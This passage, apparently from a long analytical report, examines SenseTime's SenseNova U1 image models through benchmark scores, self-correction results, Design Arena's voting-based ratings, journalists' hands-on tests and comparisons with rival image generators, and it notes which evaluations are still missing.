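VBVR-Image tests whether a model can solve problems by drawing the answer, such as a path through a maze. The two versions of U1 scored 68.9 and 68.8, ahead of Nano Banana 2 at 62.3 and GPT Image 2 at 60.1. Most of the lead came from tasks like those in the benchmark's training set. On unfamiliar kinds of task, U1 A3B scored 64.0, about the same as Nano Banana 2 at 63.6, while the 8B model kept a small lead at 66.8. The benchmark was still a preview, and its authors include Lin Dahua and two of U1's senior project leads.

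Uni-MMMU tests whether drawing intermediate pictures helps a model solve puzzles. U1 8B got 87.3% of jigsaws right, but only 28.6% of mazes and none of the sliding puzzles. The A3B version solved 1.2% of the sliding puzzles. Mazes and sliding puzzles take many moves, and one wrong move can ruin all that follow. When U1 revises a poster, a later round can repair an earlier mistake, but these results are still a reason to doubt that it could stay on track for dozens of rounds. U1 Pro may be much better at this, and a published score on such puzzles would help show whether it is.

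### U1.6's rise from 86.04 to 92.28

The only published measurement of self-correction in the U1 family is for U1.6 Lite, which scored 86.04 on UltraTextBench with a single generation and 92.28 with self-correction, according to IT之家's report on SenseTime's announcement. SenseTime ran the test itself, and we found no outside run.

The test is probably *UltraText Bench* (2026), which the research group LINs-lab released the month before U1.6 appeared. The names differ only by a space, but SenseTime didn't say in its announcement who built the test, and U1.6 is not among the 24 model configurations that LINs-lab evaluated.

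*UltraText Bench* has 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, covering 24 types of scene, such as menus, invoices, comics and infographics. Each prompt gives the exact wording for between 4 and 12 areas of text, and the average prompt requests 944 characters. Q-Judger, a vision-language model built for an earlier benchmark, Qwen-Image-Bench, compares each picture with a list of the required texts and their positions. The total score combines four ratings:

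score = 0.60 × fidelity + 0.30 × clarity + 0.05 × spatial quality + 0.05 × scene quality

Fidelity covers whether the text is correct and complete, and clarity covers whether it is sharp and legible, so a score of 92.28 doesn't mean that 92.28% of the characters are right. An increase of 6.24 could come from about 10 more points for fidelity or about 21 more for clarity, and SenseTime gives no breakdown. For the café, higher fidelity would mean fewer misspellings, while higher clarity might only mean sharper letters.

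Q-Judger also makes mistakes. *UltraText Bench* documents one image with degraded small characters that received full marks, and another with visible, relevant text that received zero for accuracy. Ten people helped evaluate the automatic scores, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with Q-Judger.

IT之家 says the test used dense infographics. If SenseTime used only the infographic category, the result is based on 18 prompts instead of 432, and a few unusual images could noticeably shift the average.

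Even if the scores are accurate, the comparison favours self-correction, because the corrected version had two chances to draw each picture and the other had one. A fairer baseline would let U1.6 draw two independent pictures and keep the better one, which would take a similar amount of computation. If that also scored about 92, the written criticism would add little. SenseTime has not published such a comparison.

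A second round also helps less when a model gets the text right the first time. GPT Image 2 scored 99.35 on LINs-lab's leaderboard at its low quality setting, in a test with no separate correction stage.

### Errors that the model overlooks

An inspection can fail because the model misreads its draft. The prompt contains "BREW", so a model that has learned which words are likely may read "BERW" as "BREW" and report no fault. *UltraText Bench* cites earlier work showing that vision-language models can silently correct misspelt text. It also notes that giving a judge the full list of required texts does not prove that the judge looked at every area. A model can report that all text is correct even after a poor check.

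U1 reads text in images well but imperfectly. On OCRBench, which tests this ability, the 8B model scored 82.1 out of 100 and the A3B model scored 91.9. An 8K image also has about twice as many pixels as the largest images U1 was trained to read. Shrinking the draft to that size would reduce a character's height from 24 pixels to 17, and the inspection might then miss a fault that is visible in the full-size file.

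Research on a different model supports the idea of using a model's ability to interpret images to improve the images it generates. UniCorn, a training method from the University of Science and Technology of China and other universities, is based on the observation that models often judge pictures better than they make them. A model may recognize that a beach is on the left of a photograph but still draw it on the right, according to The Decoder's *Chinese researchers diagnose AI image models with aphasia-like disorder, develop self-healing framework*.

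UniCorn has a single model invent prompts, draw eight pictures for each, and rate them from 0 to 10 with reasons. It then trains the model on the results, including examples of turning poor pictures into better ones. The method improved the open model Bagel, especially at counting objects and arranging them in space. It also raised Bagel's score by almost ten points on a test of whether the model can recover a prompt's content from its own picture. Training took about seven hours on eight data-centre chips.

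UniCorn changes the model's weights before anyone uses it, whereas U1.6 corrects one picture at a time. The study shows that a model's own judgements contain useful information, but it does not test repeated correction of a finished poster. It starts from the problem that a model can recognize the right arrangement and still draw the wrong one. Such a model may also describe a fault correctly and then repeat it in the revision.

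### Damage to the parts that were right

U1 edits a picture by generating a new one from noise, with the old one as a reference. If U1.6 works the same way, correcting two letters means redrawing the whole infographic, which could introduce errors in words that were correct.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a poster has 200 characters, one of them wrong on average. Let each revision repair a share f of the wrong characters and spoil a share b of the correct ones:

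errors after = (1 − f) × errors before + b × (200 − errors before)

If f is 80% and b is 0.1%, one revision reduces the average from 1 error to 0.4. If b is 0.5%, the average rises to 1.2. With more rounds, the average approaches 200 × b / (f + b), which is about 0.25 in the first case and 1.24 in the second. After the first few rounds, the average hardly changes, so the benefit of a long loop depends mostly on how well the model preserves what is already right. Keeping the earlier draft when a revision is worse would help only if the model can tell which is better.

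U1 scored about 3.9 on ImgEdit, against 4.51 for the best open editing model in the comparison, and SenseTime's researchers mention content preservation as one of its weaknesses. ComfyUI Wiki reports that the full release of U1.5 scored 4.59. SenseNova says U1.5 also preserves unedited content better when editing text. This improvement may have made self-correction practical in U1.6, which came three months later.

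### Facts that the prompt leaves open

U1.6 checks its draft against the prompt, so it can only find places where the two don't match. If the café specifies a brewing time of 16 hours and the draft shows 6, the check can find the error. But if the café asks for "a suitable brewing time" and the model generates an unsuitable one, the draft still matches the prompt and passes. A second check is unlikely to help, because the network would evaluate the number with the same knowledge it used to generate it.

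U1 performed especially badly on this kind of content. In BizGenEval, a test of commercial graphics, the 8B model scored 46.3 for text but only 3.5 for knowledge on the hard questions. On the easy questions, it scored 74.6 for text and 17.9 for knowledge. Customers who need correct figures are therefore better off putting them in the prompt. The facts in SenseTime's World Cup chart, for example, depended largely on Raccoon's analysis.

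### The time each round takes

U1.5 took 33.25 seconds to generate one 2,048 × 2,048 image in 28 steps, or 26.42 seconds with optimized code, according to measurements published on Hugging Face by the developer account zerogpu-hacking (*AOTInductor packages for SenseNova-U1.5-8B-MoT*). At the faster speed, a draft and one revision would take about 53 seconds, plus the time to write the criticism, and 24 drafts would take more than ten minutes.

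Later rounds are also slower if the model keeps its old drafts, because each new patch has to draw on all of them. By the estimate used earlier for U1 8B, keeping one full-size draft adds about 15% to the computation in each step, and keeping seven roughly doubles it.

A ten-minute wait may be acceptable for a poster that would take a designer an afternoon, but less so if the first draft was already correct. A good correction loop therefore also needs a reliable way to stop early. SenseTime has not explained what makes U1 Pro stop revising an image.

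### Dividing the work among several models

Other developers split the work between components. For a travel poster that Alibaba used to demonstrate Qwen-Image-2.0, a language model first expanded a short request into a detailed prompt, according to The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy*. This provides the planning step without a unified network. A language model that can also read images could then inspect the result and call the image tool again to correct it.

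GLM-Image, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, splits the work between two modules within one system. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses "semantic tokens" to teach AI the difference*, the first module sets the layout in a small preview of about 256 tokens and then produces the tokens for the full image, which the second module uses to draw the details. Zhipu AI trains the first module for content and legible text and the second for textures and hands, so it can improve either without affecting the other. The preview fixes the layout early but is too small to show a misspelt heading.

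Separate components are easier to replace, and a separate checker is less likely to have the same weaknesses as the generator. Checking text doesn't require a large model, because a text-recognition program can extract the words from the draft and ordinary software can compare them letter by letter with the brief. This would catch "BERW" as long as the program recognized the letters correctly. A language model with a search tool could also check the brewing time, which can't be done by comparing the draft with the prompt.

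A single network helps most when revising the image. An external checker has to describe the fault in words or coordinates, and the image tool then has to find the right place and leave the rest alone. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues described earlier, a single model did better on edits that require reasoning than a pipeline that passed on a written instruction. UniCorn also found little benefit in using a stronger outside model as the judge, though it trained a model on general pictures, where exact spelling matters less.

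The two approaches can be combined, with U1.6 drawing and revising an infographic and a text-recognition program determining whether another round is needed. U1 Pro customers can already do this manually by running the finished file through such a program and sending back a list of the words that differ from the intended text.

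## How well the model performs in tests and comparisons

Few published tests involve U1 Pro itself. SenseTime has reported the model's rank on a public leaderboard and shown its own samples, and two Chinese technology outlets have tried the model. SenseTime's published benchmark scores are for the smaller open models.

### How Design Arena turns votes into a rating

The leaderboard comes from Design Arena, a website where people compare pictures by AI models without knowing which model made each one. A visitor types a prompt, and the site sends it to four randomly chosen models. According to Design Arena's *Methodology*, the visitor chooses between pictures A and B, then between C and D. The visitor then compares the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other, and a tie-breaker completes the order from first to fourth. Each of the five choices counts as one vote.

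The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a strength s and assumes that the chance of model i beating model j is:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Every model starts with a strength of 1. The software adjusts the strengths until the formula predicts about as many wins for each model as it actually had, and then converts them:

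rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength)

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B. A's strength is 1.5 times B's, and its rating is about 70 points higher. If B beats model C at the same rate, the formula predicts that A would beat C in 69% of votes, even if voters have never compared the two. This lets the site rank many models without testing every pair. According to its *Changelog* (2025), Design Arena adopted the formula in October 2025 after finding an oversight in its earlier ranking system.

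A rating based on few comparisons is imprecise. Design Arena generally treats a model's rating as preliminary until the model has about 200 comparisons. If a model has won half of 200 comparisons, its true win rate could plausibly be from 43% to 57%, a margin of error of about 48 rating points in either direction. With 50 comparisons, the minimum for the site's main charts, the margin is about 100 points.

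The real uncertainty is greater because the votes in one session are not independent. A model appears in an average of 2.5 of a session's five comparisons, always with the same picture, so its 200 comparisons come from only about 80 pictures. One lucky picture can win several votes.

Even a precise rating measures only which picture people prefer. A poster with the wrong date can win because it looks better, since visitors may not check every word against the prompt. The rating also leaves out the price, the waiting time and the number of attempts a designer would need. It is a poor test of 8K output too. Two pictures side by side on a full-HD screen have at most about a million pixels each, while an 8K picture has 33 million, so visitors can't see most of the fine detail unless they zoom in.

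Design Arena also earns most of its money from companies whose models it ranks. A profile by the investment research firm Sacra, *Design Arena*, estimates the site's annualized revenue at $60 million in July 2026, mainly from evaluation contracts with AI developers. Sacra considers this dependence a risk to the site's credibility. Blind voting keeps visitors from favouring a brand but doesn't remove the site's financial interest in good relations with developers. Sacra does not name SenseTime as a customer.

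### SenseTime's claim about its rank

In a business update on 18 November, SenseTime (2026) said that U1 Pro ranked behind only the GPT Image 2 series in Design Arena's latest update. It also said the model was "significantly ahead" of Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and of Grok Image 2. SenseTime gave no rating, number of votes, category or exact date for the ranking, so the claim depends on the company's own account.

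Design Arena has separate categories for images, image editing, logos, slides and data visualization, among others. The category matters because a model that makes attractive pictures from scratch may be much worse at editing them. The rating matters too, since a small lead and a large one can produce the same rank. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, and a 100-point lead means about 64%.

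"Series" is also ambiguous. By November, OpenAI had released GPT Image 2, 2.5 and 2.6, some in several versions. If the series includes all of them, U1 Pro could have been second among developers but sixth or lower among models.

Other leaderboards provide no confirmation so far. Arena, a competing site that also uses blind votes, ranked the following models in the week of 23 to 29 November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026):

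| Model | Rank | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1 | 1430 ± 5 | 83,564 |
| GPT Image 2 (medium) | 4 | 1382 ± 4 | 117,586 |
| MAI Image 2.7 (Microsoft) | 5 | 1378 ± 8 | 8,358 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 8 | 1318 ± 7 | 9,912 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 9 | 1305 ± 5 | 56,387 |
| Seedream 5.5 (ByteDance) | 11 | 1296 ± 8 | 9,209 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 19 | 1247 ± 4 | 122,298 |

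IT之家 lists the top ten and the Chinese models below them, down to 26th place, and names Seedream 5.5 as the highest-ranked Chinese model. U1 Pro is not on the list. Its absence doesn't contradict SenseTime, because Arena adds a model only after the model has received enough votes, and U1 Pro may not have been entered.

On Arena, GPT Image 2 scores 77 points above Nano Banana 2.1, so it should win about 61% of votes between the two. If the gap on Design Arena is similar, SenseTime's description could mean that U1 Pro is almost level with GPT Image 2 or only slightly better than Nano Banana 2.1.

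A third site, Artificial Analysis, also collects blind votes. In late September, about a week after U1 Pro's production release, the site's *Text to Image Leaderboard* listed 165 models, none of them from SenseTime.

A rating from one site can't be compared with a rating from another, or even with an older one from the same site. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) puts GPT Image 2 at 1,339 on Artificial Analysis in September, while the late-September list has it at 1,171. Artificial Analysis fixes FLUX.2 [dev] at 1,000 and rates other models relative to it, so changing the reference model would shift every rating. If SenseTime publishes a rating for U1 Pro, it can be compared only with rivals' ratings from the same site, category and date.

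### What journalists tried

QbitAI (量子位), a Chinese technology outlet, tried U1 Pro in July. Its tasks were a long 8K scroll of the 24 solar terms, a laboratory poster, a landscape and a film poster. The solar terms, which are the traditional Chinese divisions of the year, have two-character names and a fixed order, so anyone can check whether all 48 characters are correct and in sequence. Judging a landscape is mostly a matter of taste. Like SenseTime's July demonstrations, these pictures came from the earlier version, so the scroll would be a good task to repeat on the current service.

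智东西 tested the production version on 21 September. The outlet's own journalists wrote the prompts and judged the results.

| Task | What the journalists specified | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Poster for a rap festival | The style and the kinds of information, but no actual date, place or performers | Well designed; the model added event details |
| Character sheets for the hero and heroine of an animated fantasy series | For the hero: the type of character, the layout and accurate text | Suitable style, and the two sheets go together |
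| Collectible toy and its box | Materials, lighting and two phrases to print on the box | Realistic plastic, glass, metal and paper |
| Cover and illustrations for an article about U1.5 | The article's text and the image sizes | Precise understanding, clear composition, consistent look |
| Recruitment set with a poster, banner, leaflet, job chart and gifts | A list of items prepared with advice from the outlet's HR staff | Matching colours, with a different layout for each use |
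| New dress and background for a fashion model | A picture of the dress, and grassland instead of the seaside | Face, hair and pose largely preserved, and lighting adapted |

The journalists then tried local changes and combined several reference pictures into a comic-style instant photo.

This is the best available evidence of how U1 Pro handles ordinary office work. The recruitment set is the most informative task because the model had to keep a common style while rearranging the content for each format, rather than just resizing one poster.

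The test is much less informative about accuracy, because the festival prompt asked for correct text but supplied almost none to compare the lettering with. The model invented the missing event details, which the journalists accepted because the poster was obviously a draft. A customer who forgot to specify the venue could receive a convincing poster with an invented venue, and would have to notice the error before printing. Telling the model to leave marked blanks for missing facts may reduce this risk.

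The toy prompt specified the wording "未来城市探索家" and "FUTURE CITY EXPLORER", but the verdict covered the materials and design and didn't mention the spelling. For the article illustrations, the journalists praised the model's understanding but warned that editors still have to check whether the pictures match the text. They said one difficulty of the recruitment task was getting company details, times and places right, but their verdict covered layout and style and didn't give a count of errors.

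For the tasks in the table, 智东西 did not report how many attempts each picture took or run the same prompts on a rival model. Neither the byline nor the introduction mentions payment from SenseTime or any other commercial tie. The headline describes image models as moving towards delivering real tasks, which is also the theme of SenseTime's July press text. This similarity does not prove a commercial tie, but it is a reason to give the article's enthusiastic verdicts less weight than a blind comparison.

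The test also provides little evidence about 8K. The quoted prompts specify sizes only for the article's small cover and illustrations. The character sheets in the published article are 2,304 × 1,649 pixels, about a ninth as many pixels as an 8K picture.

SenseTime's ink-style scroll from the July conference is more ambitious than any of these pieces, and it suggests that the model can organize a crowded, very wide picture. But no outside judge checked its labels against a list, and it is unclear how many attempts the company needed to make it.

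### Benchmark scores of the smaller U1

The open U1 has many more numerical results, all of which SenseTime published in *SenseNova-U1*. The table shows its main results for long prompts, text and infographics. The months are release dates as listed on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | U1 8B | U1 A3B | Qwen-Image (Aug 2025) | Nano Banana Pro (Nov 2025) | Seedream 4.5 (Dec 2025) |
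|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench, following detailed prompts | 87.78 | 88.14 | 88.32 | 87.16 | 88.63 |
| CVTG-2K, correct words in 2 to 5 areas of text | 94.0% | 88.1% | 82.9% | 77.9% | 89.9% |
| LongText-Bench, English | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.943 | 0.981 | 0.989 |
| LongText-Bench, Chinese | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.987 |
| IGenBench, correct details in infographics | 51% | 42% | 36% | 90% | 61% |
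| IGenBench, infographics with every detail correct | 4% | 2% | 1% | 49% | 6% |

U1 is good at writing text in images but much weaker at producing correct infographics. The 8B model ranked first among the models compared on CVTG-2K and came close to the leaders on LongText-Bench. On IGenBench, only 4% of its infographics passed every check. The later infographic version reached 17%, compared with 49% for Nano Banana Pro.

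On IGenBench, the 8B model passed 74% of the checks on titles and 82% of those on decoration. It passed only 27% of the checks on whether all the data were present, and 23% of those on whether the graphics represented the values correctly, for example with bars of the right height. No published score shows whether U1 Pro shares this weakness.

On general prompts, U1 did well for its size. Both versions scored 0.91 on GenEval, compared with 0.87 for Qwen-Image, a model with 20 billion parameters. On the short prompts of TIIF-Bench, another test of following instructions, the 8B version scored 89.74, compared with 89.15 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1, which dates from April 2025, a year before U1.

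On OneIG-Bench, the 8B model scored 0.969 for English text but only 0.166 for diversity, compared with 0.277 for Seedream 3.0. Diversity measures how much the pictures for one prompt differ. A designer who asks the 8B model for ten drafts may therefore get ten similar ones, which is useful for a matching series but less useful when looking for ideas.

On the image-editing test GEdit-Bench, the 8B U1 model nearly matched Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a specialized open editor, at following instructions (8.27 against 8.30), but scored lower on visual quality (7.49 against 8.20). U1.5 later improved on U1 in another editing test, so the quality gap may be smaller in newer models of the family.

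The most recent rival in these tests is GPT Image 2, which OpenAI released a week before U1. On the hard questions in BizGenEval, the test of commercial graphics, it averaged 82.1, more than twice U1 8B's 39.7. Nano Banana Pro scored 76.7, and Seedream 4.5, a major commercial model released a few months before U1, scored 30.1. U1 Pro would have to improve greatly on U1 to come close to GPT Image 2 on this test.

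SenseTime generated U1's test pictures at about 2K and shrank them to about 1K for scoring, to match the computation of other models. U1 uses large patches, so a 2,048 × 2,048 picture has as many tokens as a 1,024 × 1,024 picture with 16-pixel patches. The comparison is reasonable in terms of computation, but shrinking a picture can hide rough edges and faint grid lines. None of the scores measures quality at 2K or 8K.

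The newer open models add few results that outsiders can compare. SenseTime itself measured U1.6's gain from self-correction on UltraTextBench. The rise of about 10% in the aesthetic score from U1.5 Lite to U1.6 Lite also comes from SenseTime's own testing, which IT之家 describes as an internal evaluation by users.

### U1 Pro and its rivals

U1 Pro's clearest advantage over most rivals is its maximum output size. The ratings below come from Artificial Analysis's late-September list and Arena's late-November list.

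| Model | Largest output | Access | Artificial Analysis | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova U1 Pro | 8K | Raccoon, SenseNova Studio, API | Not listed | No rating found |
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 4K | ChatGPT, API | 1171 | 1382 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 2K setting, or a size in pixels; maximum not found | API | 1079 | 1247 |
| Hy Image 3.5 Preview (Tencent) | Not found | Yuanbao chatbot, Tencent's editing and design tools, API | 975 | No rating found |
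| Kling Image 4.0 | 8K | Not found | Not listed | No rating found |

The 4K figure for GPT Image 2 comes from *GPT Image 2 от OpenAI против Nano Banana 2 от Google* (2026), a page on the Russian website takoekino.pro, so a buyer who depends on it should check OpenAI's documentation. The settings for Seedream come from *Seedream 5 Pro*, a page for developers who use the model through Cloudflare. That page also lists support for up to ten reference images, which is useful for keeping a product or character consistent.

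Neither of the two 8K models has a rating in the table. Artificial Analysis rates an earlier Kling model, Kling Image 3.0 Omni, at 915, well below GPT Image 2. A newer version may be much better, but a large maximum size doesn't guarantee a good picture. The extra pixels are of little use for a web banner, and there is far stronger evidence that GPT Image 2 performs well. U1 Pro is worth trying for a large print with small text, despite the missing scores.

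A developer's own comparison is a poor substitute for a common test, as Tencent's Hy Image 3.5 Preview shows. Feng (2026), in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, reports that hundreds of Tencent's in-house designers compared the model with its competitors. According to Tencent, it performed as well as Seedream 5.0 Pro and slightly better than Nano Banana Pro and Qwen-Image-3.0 Pro. But in public voting on Artificial Analysis, it scored 104 points below Seedream 5.0 Pro and 125 points below Nano Banana Pro. At a 104-point gap, it should win about 35% of votes against Seedream 5.0 Pro.

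Professional designers may care more about a usable layout and the public about a striking picture, and the prompts were probably different too. But Tencent's staff were also judging their employer's product. SenseTime is likewise judging its own product when it claims that U1 Pro matches the top foreign models, so that claim needs an outside test.

### Tests that are still missing

We found no published test of U1 Pro's **text error rate at 8K**. Such a test would give the model exact wording, count the wrong, missing and extra characters in the full-size file, and report separate results for small type and for Chinese and English. It would also need a lot of text, because even if the model made no mistakes in 3,000 characters, we could only be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but one bad picture may contain many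 of them.

OpenAI claims that GPT Image 2 gets about 99% of characters right across several writing systems, according to takoekino.pro. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, only about 13% of posters with 200 characters would have every character correct. We found no comparable figure for U1 Pro.

**Consistency across a large canvas** also needs a separate test. An evaluator could ask for a wide scroll with the same logo in twelve places, a straight border and one character who appears in several scenes, then measure the logos for changes in shape or colour and check the border for breaks. The evaluator could also enlarge a 2K picture of the same scene and ask people to compare prints of it and the 8K original without knowing which was which. If they saw no difference, generating at 8K would not be worth the extra computation for that kind of picture.

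The **first-attempt success rate** is the share of pictures a customer would accept without another try. Linearity's *GPT Image 2.6 vs Seedream 5.5 vs Nano Banana* (2026) shows a simple way to start measuring it. On 4 December, the design software company gave four prompts to five models, allowed one attempt at each, and published every result. One prompt was for a festival poster with two specified lines of text. GPT Image 2.6 Flare and Seedream 5.5 wrote both lines correctly. GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2.1 produced posters with no text.

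Sunburst failed even though a version of the same model had ranked second on Arena a few days earlier. A model can win most votes and still leave out something essential to a particular job. Linearity warns that one attempt per prompt gives only a snapshot. It also has an interest in the result, since it sells a tool in which users type text as a separate layer. U1 Pro was not in the test, but anyone with access could give it the same four prompts.

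A useful estimate of how often customers accept U1 Pro's first draft would need many more drafts. If a customer accepted 40 of 50, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The test should also include a version with self-correction and report how many rounds the model used. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether the first draft was good or the model had produced several before showing one.

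The last missing measurement is the **time and cost per accepted image**. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost is:

cost per accepted image = (price per attempt + cost of checking it) / share accepted

Checking pictures can easily cost more than generating them. Artificial Analysis lists GPT Image 2 at its high setting at about 21 cents for a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and Hy Image 3.5 Preview at 2.4 cents. Suppose a designer paid $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each picture, which adds $1. If the 21-cent model succeeds 80% of the time, each accepted picture costs about $1.51. If the 2.4-cent model succeeds 20% of the time, each accepted picture costs $5.12. These success rates are invented, but a model with a lower price per picture can cost more per accepted picture if it fails often enough.

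An 8K poster takes longer to check than a small picture because a person has to zoom in and read it section by section. U1 Pro could therefore be worth a high price per image if its self-correction reliably removed mistakes. Otherwise, the extra checking and repeat attempts could make it expensive even at a low price per image. A design studio could test this by running 20 or 30 past jobs through the service and recording the number of attempts, the minutes spent checking and the final bill.
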